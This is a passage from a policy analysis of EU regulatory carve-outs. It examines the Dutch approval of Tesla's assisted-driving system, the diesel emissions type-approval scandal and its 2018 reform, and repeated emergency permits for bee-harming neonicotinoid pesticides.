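Even with no deaths, it would take 600 million kilometres of driving to exclude a rate above 5 deaths per billion kilometres. At the pace of those ten weeks, the Dutch fleet would need almost five years. The newest Teslas are probably safer than the average car, so showing equivalence with them would take longer. Driving in more countries would produce the evidence sooner, which is a fair argument for other states to accept the approval, but doing so would expose their own road users to the risk.

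The 1.8 million kilometres of data that the RDW had before it decided are even weaker evidence about deaths. The RDW's finding of equivalence must rest on its own tests and probably on more frequent events, such as minor collisions or sudden driver interventions. Such events can be good evidence because they happen often enough, but the RDW has not published the results.

The system may also look safer in its early months than it will later. People tend to watch a new feature closely, and the main safety worry is that they stop once it has worked well for a while. The RDW has asked Tesla for monthly rather than annual reports for now. If the RDW published them, others could see whether drivers intervene later as they get used to the system.

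### Which states followed and which held out

A Tesla policy manager lobbied Swedish officials for recognition four days after the Dutch announcement, before regulators had reviewed any documentation, according to emails Reuters describes in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Tesla also approached Estonia and Finland.

Lithuania and Estonia were among the first to accept the Dutch approval. On 20 May the Greek government said it planned a law to recognise it too, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*. ETSC wrote to transport ministers on 12 June to urge them to wait, but left out Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania because their governments had already accepted the approval. By early December twelve states had accepted it, most recently Italy, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted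 Driving*. Reuters put the number at nearly a dozen and noted that most of the states were small.

The Nordic countries acted separately. Denmark accepted the Dutch approval, while Sweden indicated in June that it might vote against the system because of how it handled speed limits. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, expected the committee to vote in October. France, one of the most vocal critics, objected to the system's speeding and driver monitoring. It refused the system in July and announced in September that it would run its own tests. Germany has not accepted the Dutch approval either.

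Sweden's complaint concerned the speed offset, a setting that let drivers have the car exceed the posted limit by up to 50%. Where the limit was 50 km/h, the car could go 75 km/h, at which it carries more than twice as much energy into a collision as at 50 km/h. In the autumn Tesla cut the maximum offset to 10%, or 55 km/h in the same example, and the setting now resets to zero each time the car is started. Drivers have to hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and the car warns inattentive drivers sooner. Tesla also dropped the name Full Self-Driving, which critics had long considered misleading.

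The Netherlands sent the Commission a revised list of changes on 10 November. By then the committee had discussed the file at two meetings without voting. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next meeting was postponed from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, and that its draft agenda was the first to mention a possible vote. Jakobi reported on 2 December that the Commission was preparing a draft decision. The Commission had said in a letter that all parties involved still considered technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns.

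Two days later the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote yes. His ministry had asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and respond promptly to French drivers' feedback. Loupia (2026) explained in *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE* on 5 December that a favourable vote would allow Tesla to offer the system in France, but Tesla would choose when to activate it and on which cars. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders that he expected EU approval before the end of the month.

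The outcome is still open. The Netherlands, the twelve states that followed it and France make fourteen, one short of the number required, even if all vote yes. They probably also fall well short of the population requirement.

### The dispute over the evidence

The RDW's main claim is that the system makes "a positive contribution to road safety" when drivers use it correctly. ETSC replied in its letter to ministers, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), that independent research had found no benefit from assisted driving beyond that of the crash-avoidance technologies EU law already requires, such as emergency braking. Article 39 requires equal safety, not an improvement, so this objection goes further than the law does. But the RDW's claim depends on drivers using the system correctly, and ETSC argues that drivers become less attentive the more capable such a system seems. If so, the car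 could be as safe as its rivals in careful tests by professionals but more dangerous when ordinary owners drive it.

The US road safety regulator is investigating the American version of Tesla's system for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras work badly. The RDW says that American and European cars use different software, so their versions are not comparable. That is a reasonable reply to the investigations, but it also means that Tesla cannot use its much longer American record to support the European system. The software difference also does not explain complaints from the Netherlands, where drivers have filmed the European version crossing solid lane lines.

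Reuters reported on 15 June that Tesla had presented misleading safety data to European regulators, as ETSC noted that month. Soon afterwards, the RDW stressed that it had validated Tesla's method of collecting data and gathered its own data rather than relying on the manufacturer alone. If that is right, misleading marketing figures would have had little influence on the Dutch decision, although they might have influenced governments that accepted it without a detailed review.

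Outsiders cannot check the RDW's safety claim. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), sent six days after the approval, ETSC asked the RDW to publish the evidence for it and details of the driver monitoring. ETSC also asked whether the RDW had tested the system in other member states, whose roads and traffic differ. The RDW's public explanation in June gave the number of tests and hours but no results. The RDW said that type-approval files contain commercially sensitive information and that the law limits what it can disclose.

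Some secrecy is defensible because a rival could learn a lot from detailed test files. But in 2018 ETSC proposed several remedies that would not require a maker to reveal its designs. The Commission could name the maker and the system, describe the tests, and publish redacted drafts before the committee meets. The committee could publish an explanation of why it considers a system safe. In the Tesla case everyone knows the maker, but the reasoning is still mostly hidden. Other governments are better placed than the public because Article 39 entitles them to the file, but this helps only if they read it before accepting the approval.

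ETSC also warned ministers not to decide "under commercial or public pressure", and the lobbying in Sweden gives some support to this worry. Acceptance is voluntary, though, and a small authority may reasonably conclude that it would learn little by repeating 18 months of Dutch work. But a dozen acceptances can look like a dozen separate assessments when most of the evidence behind them may come from a single authority.

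### Whether the vote or the acceptances mattered more

The coming vote probably did more than the national acceptances to change the product. Reuters attributed Tesla's changes to pressure from France, Germany and other European countries, and the changes match the complaints about speed and driver monitoring. France and Germany could have kept the system off their own roads without any vote, so part of their influence came from the size of their car markets, much like California's in Vogel's account. The vote gave them additional influence because, if they had helped to defeat the proposal, Tesla would also have lost access to the countries that had already accepted the system.

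The acceptances mattered more for timing. They let Tesla gain customers in about a dozen more countries before the EU had decided, and they made a refusal harder, because governments would be taking away a feature that people were already using. This may have weakened some sceptics' opposition, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and the changes Tesla made are an obvious alternative explanation for France's change of position.

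Early acceptance also meant that from April until the autumn, drivers in the Netherlands and the states that followed could use a version with the 50% speed margin, which several other governments considered unsafe. Nobody has shown that this hurt anyone. Still, the improvements that France and Germany obtained came too late for the first months of use, and a government that had waited would have received the stricter version without negotiating for it.

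One drawback of a majority vote, compared with voluntary acceptance, is that it can bind countries that object. If the committee approves the system, the approval will be valid in Sweden even if Sweden votes no.

### The four signs

There is little evidence that applicants cluster with a lenient authority. BMW applied to its home authority, and the maker of the 2017 lane-change system probably did too. Tesla builds its European cars near Berlin but applied in the Netherlands, where it has its European headquarters. Nothing suggests that another authority had turned Tesla down.

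The Dutch checks were long and involved a lot of independent testing, so the approval does not look careless. Other governments rejected the speed margin that the RDW had allowed, but this was a visible feature, not a hidden defect that the RDW had missed. Without the test results, it is impossible to say whether the rest of the assessment was equally thorough.

Other states relaxed their position by accepting the approval, some of them quickly. There is no evidence that they feared losing firms, and accepting a driver-assistance system does not bring them a factory. The larger states held out and obtained stricter conditions, which is closer to a race to the top than a race to the bottom.

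The effect on the common rule is still unknown. If the vote passes, the Commission would have to propose changes to UN Regulation 171, probably to allow hands-off driving in towns with manoeuvres that the car starts itself. The safety floor could fall if the new rule allows this without the 10% speed limit margin and the tighter driver monitoring that persuaded France.

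## One approval valid everywhere: vehicle type-approval and the diesel emissions scandal

The Dutch approval of Tesla's system applied only in the Netherlands until other states chose to accept it. An ordinary type-approval is valid in every member state immediately, as many financial licences are. The car must meet the common rules in full, so this is not a carve-out, but one national authority decides for all the others whether it does. In the diesel scandal of 2015, millions of cars exceeded the emissions limits on the road even though the written limits were the same everywhere.

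### How ordinary type-approval worked

A new car model has to meet more than 70 technical, safety and environmental requirements. Before the 2018 reform, the maker could apply for approval to the authority of any member state. That authority normally left the testing to a "technical service", a testing body it had accredited, which the maker chose and paid. According to *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, makers usually collected separate certificates for parts and systems before applying for approval of the whole car. A maker could get its emissions certificate in one country and the certificate for the whole car in another.

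When the Commission proposed the reform, it said the system rested on "mutual trust", the news site EUbusiness reported. National authorities applied the rules, and no EU body checked their work. The Commission had reviewed these arrangements in 2013 and saw "no need for a major overhaul", according to *European Car Testing*, from the trade publisher Automotive IQ.

An authority in this position has the same reason to be lenient as the host state in the worked example. Its state keeps the whole fee and any jobs at a local maker, while the exhaust fumes go wherever people drive the cars. The authority can be lenient without breaking or changing any rule, by running the required test and looking no further.

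### What the testers found

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), including nitrogen dioxide, which damages health. The EU NOx limit for new diesel cars fell from 500 milligrams per kilometre in 2001 to 180 in 2011 and 80 in 2015. Cars had to meet it on rollers in a laboratory, over a fixed 20-minute cycle with an average speed of 34 km/h. Makers knew every acceleration in advance and could also prepare the test car, for example by adjusting the brakes and tyre pressure or disconnecting the alternator.

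In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of breaking American emissions limits. The company admitted that 11 million of its diesel vehicles worldwide contained a defeat device, software that recognised the laboratory test and ran the full exhaust cleaning only during it. Independent testers had raised the alarm after measuring emissions from several Volkswagens on American roads. Californian officials asked the company for an explanation, did not believe its answers and threatened to refuse approval for a 2016 model. Volkswagen then confessed. A European authority would have found it harder to make that threat, because the company could have taken its next model to another member state for approval.

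Authorities in eight European countries then retested diesel cars, mainly ones they had approved themselves. Almost all the cars that met the two newest standards, Euro 5 and Euro 6, exceeded the limits on the road, some by more than ten times. The table gives averages that the ICCT had calculated.

| Standard for diesel cars | Legal limit (mg of NOx per km) | Average on the road | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
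| Euro 5 | 180 | about 800 | 4.4 |
| Euro 6, before the road test | 80 | about 450 | 5.6 |

The newer cars were cleaner, but on average they still emitted two and a half times what the older standard allowed.

### The exception for protecting the engine

EU law had already banned defeat devices in 2007, except those needed to protect the engine from damage or accident and to operate the car safely. Carmakers interpreted this exception very broadly. Many reduced exhaust cleaning when the weather was colder or hotter than a certain range, arguing that the equipment would otherwise clog. The official test took place at 20 to 30 °C, well inside that range.

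Germany's vehicle authority even accepted this in the software Volkswagen installed to repair its cars. With the update, some models cleaned their exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 °C, and Germany is colder than that for most of the year. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that preventing clogging and wear did not justify a defeat device. In 2022 it added that makers could not use the exception for a device that would have to operate for most of the year. Until those rulings, each authority had interpreted the exception for itself, and the people who knew most about what the engine needed usually worked for the maker.

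### What the inquiry and the Commission did

The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in December 2015. Its final report, summarised by the European Parliament (2017), confirmed the large gap between approval tests and real driving. The committee also found that authorities and technical services did only the minimum checks the law required, and that fees were a significant source of their revenue. Most tests took place in the makers' own laboratories, where engineers could rehearse many times before inviting the technical service to watch the final run.

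No national authority suspected or searched for defeat devices, according to an account of the findings by the Lithuanian news site L24. Governments and the Commission had known for more than a decade that diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy, one of the two members of parliament who drafted the report, blamed "undue delays in decision-making, negligence and maladministration", according to EUbusiness.

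The Commission could not fine the carmakers, so it opened proceedings against governments. It acted against Czechia, Greece and Lithuania because they had no system of penalties for carmakers, and against Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom because they had approved cars from the Volkswagen group but had not penalised it. By February 2019, according to the European Court of Auditors, no member state had fined any carmaker for breaking type-approval rules.

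Some countries used other laws instead. The Dutch consumer authority fined Volkswagen €450,000, the maximum for unfair commercial practices, and Italy's antitrust authority fined it €5 million. In Germany, the company agreed to pay €1 billion to Lower Saxony, a state that controls a fifth of Volkswagen's votes. The United States imposed much larger penalties, a $1.45 billion civil penalty and a $2.8 billion criminal fine, and Volkswagen also had to repair most of the cars or take them off the market.

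### Germany, Italy and Fiat

Italy's government was the eighth to face proceedings. In 2016 German tests suggested that some Fiat Chrysler diesels reduced their exhaust cleaning after about 22 minutes, while the official test lasted about 20. Italy had approved the cars, and its transport ministry said it had found no illegal device. Germany could not withdraw an Italian approval, so it took the disagreement to the Commission, which could mediate but not impose a solution. In 2017 the Commission opened proceedings against Italy for failing to deal with the concerns about Fiat Chrysler's emission strategies.

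Germany was hardly a neutral critic, since its own authority had approved many of the Volkswagens and had not fined the company. But its complaint was specific, and the system gave a state with such a complaint few ways to act on it. German drivers could keep buying the Italian-approved cars as long as Italy stood by its certificate.

### Lenient authorities or a weak test

Transport & Environment (T&E), which campaigns for cleaner transport, gave two explanations of how the authorities failed. It complained in EU Reporter that carmakers could still go "shopping" for the authority that offered the best deal. In *Commission proposes to bring carmakers into line after dieselgate*, it instead mainly blamed national authorities' "cosy relationship with carmakers". These are different problems, because stopping carmakers from choosing their authority would not stop a government from protecting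 its own industry.

Some evidence suggests that makers used authorities with which they had no obvious connection. Luxembourg had approved Volkswagen group cars although it has no large carmaker of its own. New rules base each authority's recheck workload on the approvals it has granted. Under these rules, the Commission expected Luxembourg's authority to recheck about five models a year, about as many as France's or Spain's. Authorities also differed in how they supervised testers. The preamble in the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2017) acknowledges that national methods for assessing technical services had tended to diverge.

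But makers may choose an authority because it is quick, works in a convenient language or knows their cars. The Swedish Transport Agency's *In-Service Conformity Report 2024* (2025) lists BMW, Volkswagen, Hyundai and Kia among the makers whose cars the agency had to recheck. Sweden is an unlikely choice for a firm that wants to avoid scrutiny because, according to the European Court of Auditors, every other state that had been testing vehicles already on the market had stopped by 2019.

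Most of the excess pollution probably came from the weak test, since it affected cars from nearly every maker, whichever authority had approved them. Carbon dioxide figures showed a similar gap, with official emissions from new cars falling by almost 31% between 2001 and 2016 but emissions on the road falling by only 9%. The strongest evidence came after the EU added a road test with portable measuring equipment. By November 2018, 463 diesel models from 28 brands met a NOx limit of 168 mg/km in that test, although makers could still choose any authority. Public anger after the scandal may also have pushed makers to cut emissions, but without the new test they would probably have lacked a clear target.

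This does not rule out that carmakers' freedom to choose an authority weakened the checks. If all the authorities had relaxed their checks for fear of losing customers, the cars they approved would also have polluted at similar rates, and a comparison between authorities would not reveal the effect. The American case makes that explanation less necessary. Volkswagen could not choose a more lenient regulator in the United States, yet its cars passed there from 2009 until the scandal. American carmakers also run their own approval tests, and the EPA repeats only about 15% of them.

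The two systems differed more in their response to the discovery. The home-state explanation fits this stage better than shopping does. Germany did not penalise Volkswagen under type-approval law, Italy defended Fiat's approvals, and Germany opposed reform of the system, according to T&E's *MEPs and Commission must stand up for citizens*. No case on record involves a maker that moved to a new authority after a refusal, but this is weak evidence against shopping, because authorities that ran only the standard test had little reason to refuse anyone.

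### The 2018 reform

The European Union's Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, left approval with national authorities. The inquiry's report had called for a dedicated EU agency, according to the environmental group Bellona (2017), but legislators gave new powers to the Commission instead.

The Commission now has to test vehicles on the market at its own expense. It may hire a technical service for this, but not the one that tested the model for its approval. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, at least as many as the EPA averaged between 2009 and 2013.

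Member states must also carry out one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before, with a minimum of five. States that do more than five must devote at least a fifth of the required number to emissions. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands, which registered 455,158 new cars and vans in 2016, would have to do eleven tests, three of them for emissions. A state that registers fewer than about 200,000 vehicles a year has no emissions quota. If the EU registers 12 million vehicles a year, the national quotas come to roughly 300 tests, perhaps 60 of them for emissions. That is enough to catch a defect in a popular model if authorities choose their targets well, but far too few to check most models.

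The regulation also requires the Commission to assess every authority that grants approvals, normally once every five years. Assessors examine a random sample of past approvals, but their visit may last at most three days and their recommendations are not binding. Within each state, the officials who approve cars must work separately from those who check them on the market. This addresses a problem in the old system, where an authority that found a fault in a car it had approved also exposed its own mistake.

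Makers can still choose where to apply, but they can no longer apply for the same model in another state if one authority refuses it or withdraws its approval, or if they abandon their application. Authorities can also demand access to a car's software and algorithms, which would have made it easier to find Volkswagen's device. A state that disputes another's approval, as Germany did over Fiat cars, can now refuse to recognise it. If the authority that granted the approval objects, the Commission decides after a committee of member states has voted.

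The Commission can fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. For the 8.2 million cars that Volkswagen had to recall in the EU, the maximum would have been about €250 billion. But the Commission may not fine a maker once a member state has made a final decision to penalise or clear it for the same offence. A government that wanted to protect a local company could therefore prevent a Commission fine by imposing a small one first.

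### Evidence on whether the reform works

Cars now do much better in the official tests. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reports no failures in the standard laboratory and road tests of 2023, and one failure in a durability test. If the Centre tested 40 models, the low end of its plan, and had chosen them at random, finding no failures would still be compatible with about 7% of models failing. The Swedish Transport Agency tested 55 vehicles in 2024. One exceeded the limit, but its model passed after the agency tested another car.

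The Centre also drove cars outside the standard tests, and some of them polluted heavily. Petrol cars emitted a lot of carbon monoxide when their engines burned a richer fuel mixture under high load, which makers said was necessary to protect the engine. One diesel emitted relatively high NOx at high altitude because its software had switched off part of the exhaust cleaning. The Centre traced all the high emissions to strategies that national authorities had checked and "in principle, approved". Some of these strategies may be justified, and makers now have to declare them, so authorities know what they are accepting. But national authorities still decide how far the exception for engine protection goes, and the standard tests do not cover the conditions in which it matters most.

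The authorities' own performance is harder to assess. Member states had to report to the Commission by 1 September 2025 on how they were applying the regulation. When the journalist Peter Teffer of Follow the Money asked for these reports in 2026, only three states had sent one, according to his note beside the Commission's reply (Teffer, 2026). The Commission was supposed to base its own evaluation, due by 1 September 2026, on these reports. With reports from three of the 27 states, it would struggle to judge whether checks had become equally strict everywhere.

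Legislators started to change the regulation before that evaluation was due. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify technical requirements and testing procedures for vehicles. In November 2026, three parliamentary committees backed draft rules to simplify the rulebook, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026), and the full Parliament is due to vote in December. Simpler tests are not necessarily weaker, but legislators will decide with little evidence of how the 2018 safeguards have performed.

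The reform did little about the cars already on the road. Makers recalled more than 10 million, mostly for new software. When motoring clubs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland tested nine recalled cars, the update had cut NOx by an average of 25%. More thorough repairs cut it by 60 to 95% in laboratory work. T&E (2019) complained that Europe had a single market for selling cars but not for recalling them. In T&E's *Dieselgate 10 year anniversary*, a joint letter, campaigners asked for yearly inspections of vehicles more than ten years old. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states left yearly checks of older cars out of the inspection rules they agreed provisionally in December 2026, according to ETSC's *EU drops annual checks for older cars in vehicle inspection deal* (2026).

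### The four signs

Carmakers clustered to some extent in certain countries when applying for approval. Luxembourg seems to have approved far more cars than would be expected from the size of its car industry, but nobody has shown that carmakers went there because its checks were weaker.

There is strong evidence that the checks were weak. Outsiders re-examined cars that authorities had approved and found defeat devices that none of those authorities had looked for. Authorities generally failed in this way, including those in the home countries of large carmakers.

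There is no sign that one state relaxed its checks in response to another. Authorities may all have been lenient because they feared losing business or because they relied on the same poor test, and the test explains more of the pollution.

After the scandal, the EU tightened the common rule by adding a road test and its own supervision of national authorities. The safety floor for new cars is therefore higher than it was in 2015, but people breathed the excess pollution for years before the change, and some of the cars responsible are still on the road.

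## Emergency permits for banned pesticides and unapproved biocides

Unlike a car's type-approval, an emergency permit for a pesticide applies in only one state, and for no more than 120 days. Several governments have used such permits for years in a row to allow insecticides that the EU had banned from open fields because they endanger bees, although the worked example suggests these permits should be among the safer carve-outs, since most of the harm stays in the state that grants them.

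### How an emergency permit works

The European Union approves active substances, the ingredients that kill pests or weeds, and each member state then authorises products that contain them. Article 53 of *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) lets a state allow a product without the usual authorisation, for "limited and controlled use", if no other reasonable means would contain a danger.

Applicants for emergency permits are typically growers' associations, cooperatives or regional administrations, according to the European Commission's *Guidance on Emergency Authorisations According to Article 53* (2021). A manufacturer may apply on behalf of growers, but states should refuse an application that serves only the industry's interests. The national authority checks the application. An ordinary authorisation can take 18 months, too long for an outbreak, so the Commission asks authorities to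 apply the normal safety requirements "as far as possible". A growers' association mainly has to prove that it needs the product, with no equivalence test like the one for new vehicle technologies.

After the permit takes effect, the state must immediately tell the Commission and the other states. A public database includes a summary but not the supporting studies. The Commission may then ask the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, for an opinion within a month. After that, it can propose that the state withdraw, change or not repeat the permit, and national officials vote on the proposal.

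Article 53 lets a state grant the same permit again the next year unless the Commission intervenes. The guidance discourages repeat permits and calls for evidence that someone is looking for a lasting solution, but it does not bind governments. The 120-day limit also restricts little for a farmer who sows once a year and needs the product for only a few weeks. Lithuania's permits for rapeseed in 2017 ran from 1 March to 28 June, which is exactly 120 days and covers the whole sowing season. Article 46 of the AI Act, which has a similar purpose, does not set a number of days.

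### Seeds coated with banned insecticides

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that seed companies often apply as a coating, which the plant absorbs as it grows. Farmers buy the coated seed before they know whether insects will come, which fits poorly with the idea of an emergency.

In 2013 the Commission banned the outdoor use of certain crop seeds coated with the neonicotinoids clothianidin, imidacloprid or thiamethoxam. In 2018 it banned all outdoor use of the three substances, after EFSA had found high risks to bees in most crops. Farmers harvest sugar beet before it flowers, so bees have little reason to visit it. But EFSA could not exclude a high long-term risk from the dust of coated beet seed, and it found risks from plants that later grow in the same field.

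Romania had been granting emergency permits for coated seeds since February 2014 and Lithuania since February 2016. In September 2017 the Commission asked EFSA to review the permits granted by Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania. EFSA published its reports nine months later. It assessed only whether growers had an alternative, as EFSA's *Neonicotinoids* acknowledges, and did not cover the measures states had taken to protect bees.

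EFSA found that growers could have used another authorised product in three of the six combinations of crop and pest it examined for Romania, and in two of the four it examined for Lithuania. In July 2018 the Commission asked both governments to stop permitting neonicotinoids on rapeseed against flea beetles. Both answered that their permits were justified. Neither a committee of national officials nor the appeal committee gave an opinion on a ban, which left the Commission to decide alone. It did so in February 2020, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/152* (2020) for Romania and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/153* (2020) for Lithuania.

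The decisions came more than two years after the request to EFSA and covered only that one crop and its flea beetles. Two weeks earlier, Romania's agriculture ministry had permitted neonicotinoids on maize and sugar beet seed, according to *What's the buzz?*, an article on the Romanian news site Universul. The supervision worked, but far too slowly for permits that last four months.

### The sugar beet permits

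Sugar beet became the main dispute after 2018. In *Pesticides*, EFSA announced a review of 21 permits that ten states had granted for 2020. Its 2021 report covered 17 permits in 11 states, including permits for 2021. Austria was no longer on the list, and France and Germany had been added.

This time EFSA found all 17 permits justified. Either growers had no alternative, chemical or otherwise, or the pest might have become resistant to the alternatives. This is the best evidence in the growers' favour, because EFSA's own findings led to the ban. EFSA looked at the states' original applications and full evaluations, translated into English, and at their ongoing research.

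Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe, a campaign group, objected that EFSA had used the wrong method, a 2017 protocol made for a different exception in the regulation. It also argued that neither the applicants nor the governments had proved that no alternative existed. The objection is partly fair. EFSA used the protocol to check whether there were other ways of controlling the pest, and a crop that growers have protected with coated seed for years will have few tested alternatives. But this does not show that the permits were unjustified in 2020, when farmers had to sow with what was available.

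EFSA has since written protocols for Article 53. Streissl (2025), in *Emergency Authorization Protocols and Related Public Consultation*, described the task as judging permits in light of the EU's strategies on biodiversity and sustainable farming. The *Protocol for the evaluation of emergency authorisations of fungicides and bactericides* gives priority to sustainable alternatives and uses flowcharts to make assessments more uniform. In May and June 2026, EFSA offered national assessors and growers' associations training in the protocol and searching a repository of alternative methods.

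### The judgment of January 2023

In October 2018, five months after the outdoor ban, Belgium permitted two neonicotinoid products for coating sugar beet seed. In December it allowed the sowing of coated beet, carrot and lettuce seed, among others. PAN Europe, a beekeeper and the Belgian group Nature et Progrès challenged the permits in Belgium's highest administrative court, the Council of State, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

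In *Pesticide Action Network Europe ASBL and Others v État belge* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Belgium, mainly because of the wording of Article 53. The article exempts states from the need for an ordinary authorisation, but it does not mention the separate provision under which the Commission can ban coated seeds, so states cannot use Article 53 to escape such a ban. The judges added that the regulation puts health and the environment ahead of crop yields, and that allowing seeds "the harmfulness of which has been proved" would reverse that order.

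The ruling is narrow. The judges confirmed that states may still permit products whose active substance has no EU approval at all, so a substance that simply lost its approval can be easier to permit than one that the Commission expressly banned for seeds. The Belgian court had also asked whether a danger that is "foreseeable, common and even cyclical" counts as special circumstances. The judges did not answer that question, which bears most directly on renewals, because the first ruling had already settled the case.

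Belgium read the judgment more narrowly than France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État. The Belgian government's *Interpretation and application of the ruling by Belgium* (2023) concluded that the judgment applied to seeds coated with five substances, the three neonicotinoids and two fungicides. Belgium still considered permits possible for spraying and for substances whose approval did not expressly forbid coated seeds. The Conseil d'État held that France's beet permits for 2021 and 2022 had been illegal. Its *Neonicotinoids* states that no exemption is possible once the Commission has formally banned a pesticide.

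The same Belgian paper mentions permits for coating seeds meant only for export from the EU. The Commission had ruled out such permits in its 2021 guidance, because seed sown outside the EU does not protect any crop inside it. For these permits, Belgium assessed only product quality and the exposure of workers who handled the product. They come closest to the hosting gain in the worked example, because they brought business to Belgian seed companies and left most of the environmental risk abroad.

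Belgium stopped granting permits for the five substances from the day of the ruling. Its Council of State annulled the contested permits in October 2023, according to *Neonicotinoids, Belgian Council of State annuls Belgium’s abusive derogations*, by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. This was almost five years after the first permits, and farmers had long since sown the seed.

### How many permits, and for what

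In *Beyond the urgency*, Carisio, Simon Delso and Tosi (2024) counted 3,173 emergency permits in the Commission's database between 2017 and 2021, or 593 to 660 a year. One of the three works for BeeLife, a beekeepers' organisation. About 12% of the permits ran longer than the 120 days the law allows, and a fungicide permit in Spain lasted forty months.

Counting each combination of state, substance, crop and pest as one use, states renewed permits for 37% of uses in a later year, and for 3% in every year of the period. One of the most common targets was *Drosophila suzukii*, a fruit fly that has lived in Europe since 2008. It is a real problem for cherry growers, but it is hard to call a pest an emergency when it has returned every summer for over a decade.

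Most of the permits did not involve banned substances. In 2021, 62% of cases extended an authorised product to a new use, and 17% concerned products that the state had not authorised but whose ingredients the EU had approved. The remaining 21% involved a substance without EU approval. The table shows some of the most frequent ones.

| Active substance | EU approval in 2021 | Permits, 2017–2021 | States | Most permits in one state |
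|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyantraniliprole (insecticide) | yes | 170 | 17 | Germany, 35 |
| Spinosad (insecticide) | yes | 96 | 13 | France, 36 |
| Thiamethoxam (neonicotinoid) | no | 81 | 17 | Hungary, 15 |
| Clothianidin (neonicotinoid) | no | 59 | 14 | Hungary, 20 |
| 1,3-dichloropropene (soil fumigant) | no | 57 | 7 | Portugal, 17 |

The two neonicotinoids are extremely poisonous to bees. Eating about four or five billionths of a gram kills half of honey bees. Four of nine studies that looked for unapproved substances in bees, honey or pollen found some that states had allowed through emergency permits. Carisio and colleagues attribute these findings to the permits or to illegal use, but clothianidin could also come from earlier legal use, because it breaks down slowly in soil.

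PAN Europe's *Banned pesticides still in use in the EU* used the same database but covered only 24 substances that are normally not approved and that the group considers highly hazardous. It reported 236 permits for 14 of them between 2019 and 2022. Neonicotinoids made up 47.5% of the permits (about 112), followed by the weedkiller diquat. The total is much lower than Carisio and colleagues' total because it leaves out approved substances, and selecting hazardous substances makes the average permit look more dangerous than it is.

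National trends differ. The yearly figures in the Spanish Ministry of Agriculture's *ES HRI2, 2011-2022* (2024) add up to 28 authorisations in 2011, 122 in 2014 and 30 in 2022, so Spain's fall came before the judgment. Across the EU, an official risk indicator based on these permits rose by 50% between 2011 and 2017, while the indicator based on pesticide sales fell by 20%, according to Agence Europe. The ordinary rules seem to have been getting stricter while the use of exceptions grew.

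### The case for the permits

Farm ministries also complain about this pattern, in which the EU withdraws substances faster than growers can replace them. Austria's agriculture minister, Norbert Totschnig, told colleagues in June 2025 that 104 active substances had not been renewed between 2014 and 2023, as Agence Europe's *Austria calls for greater availability of plant protection products on market* reported. If a substance is withdrawn before a substitute has gone through an 18-month procedure, an emergency permit fills the gap. On this view, permits are frequent because the authorisation system is slow. The high share of permits for new uses of approved products supports this view.

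After the judgment, officials from 24 states met the Commission. Several warned of severe consequences for sugar beet, maize and sunflower, according to the European Commission's *Informal Technical Meeting on emergency authorisations* (2023). Three insisted they could guarantee safe use under Article 53. Some states check more than the article requires. Belgium says it carries out a full risk assessment before each permit, and the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Derogations* makes proof of safe use a condition for a permit.

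These arguments are stronger for a single-season permit than for a repeated one. A permit that growers expect to get again next year gives them less reason to change methods and lowers the reward for a company that might develop a substitute.

### Did states copy one another?

These permits could plausibly lead to a race to the bottom, because sugar from different states competes in one market and growers barred from using coated seed bear higher costs or larger losses. In a letter to the Commission, PAN Europe (2023) complained that the permits deprived farmers of a level playing field.

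France comes closest to a case of one state allowing a banned pesticide because its neighbours had. It had banned neonicotinoids at home and was not among the ten states with beet permits under review for 2020. In December 2020 its parliament passed a law allowing them, and permits for 2021 and 2022 followed. But aphids had spread a yellowing virus through French beet fields that summer, which is enough to explain the change. None of the official decisions and reviews gives a neighbour's permit as a reason. This is only weak evidence that neighbours' permits had no influence, because Article 53 does not recognise them as a reason and an applicant would gain nothing by mentioning them.

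A common cause fits the evidence better. The EU bans removed the same products from every member state at the same time, and aphids and beetles cross borders. Romania, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Denmark voted against the 2018 ban, and all four permitted thiamethoxam between 2017 and 2021, but so did 13 other states. This suggests that governments wanted the exception whatever their position on the ban.

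The worked example assumed that a government weighs all its residents equally. An agriculture ministry that hears from beet growers every week may give their interests more weight. The growers benefit from a permit, while beekeepers and people who care about wild insects in the same country bear much of the harm. Limiting a permit to one state's territory protects the neighbours fairly well but does not correct this imbalance.

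### After the judgment

Use of coated seed clearly fell in Belgium and France. The wider trend is less clear, because the count by Carisio and colleagues ends in 2021. By August 2023, PAN Europe had found 29 permits that year for banned pesticides in 14 states, including diquat, 1,3-dichloropropene and some neonicotinoids. Its count for 2019 to 2022 averaged 59 a year, so permits may have declined, but the two lists of substances may differ and the 2023 figure covers less than eight months.

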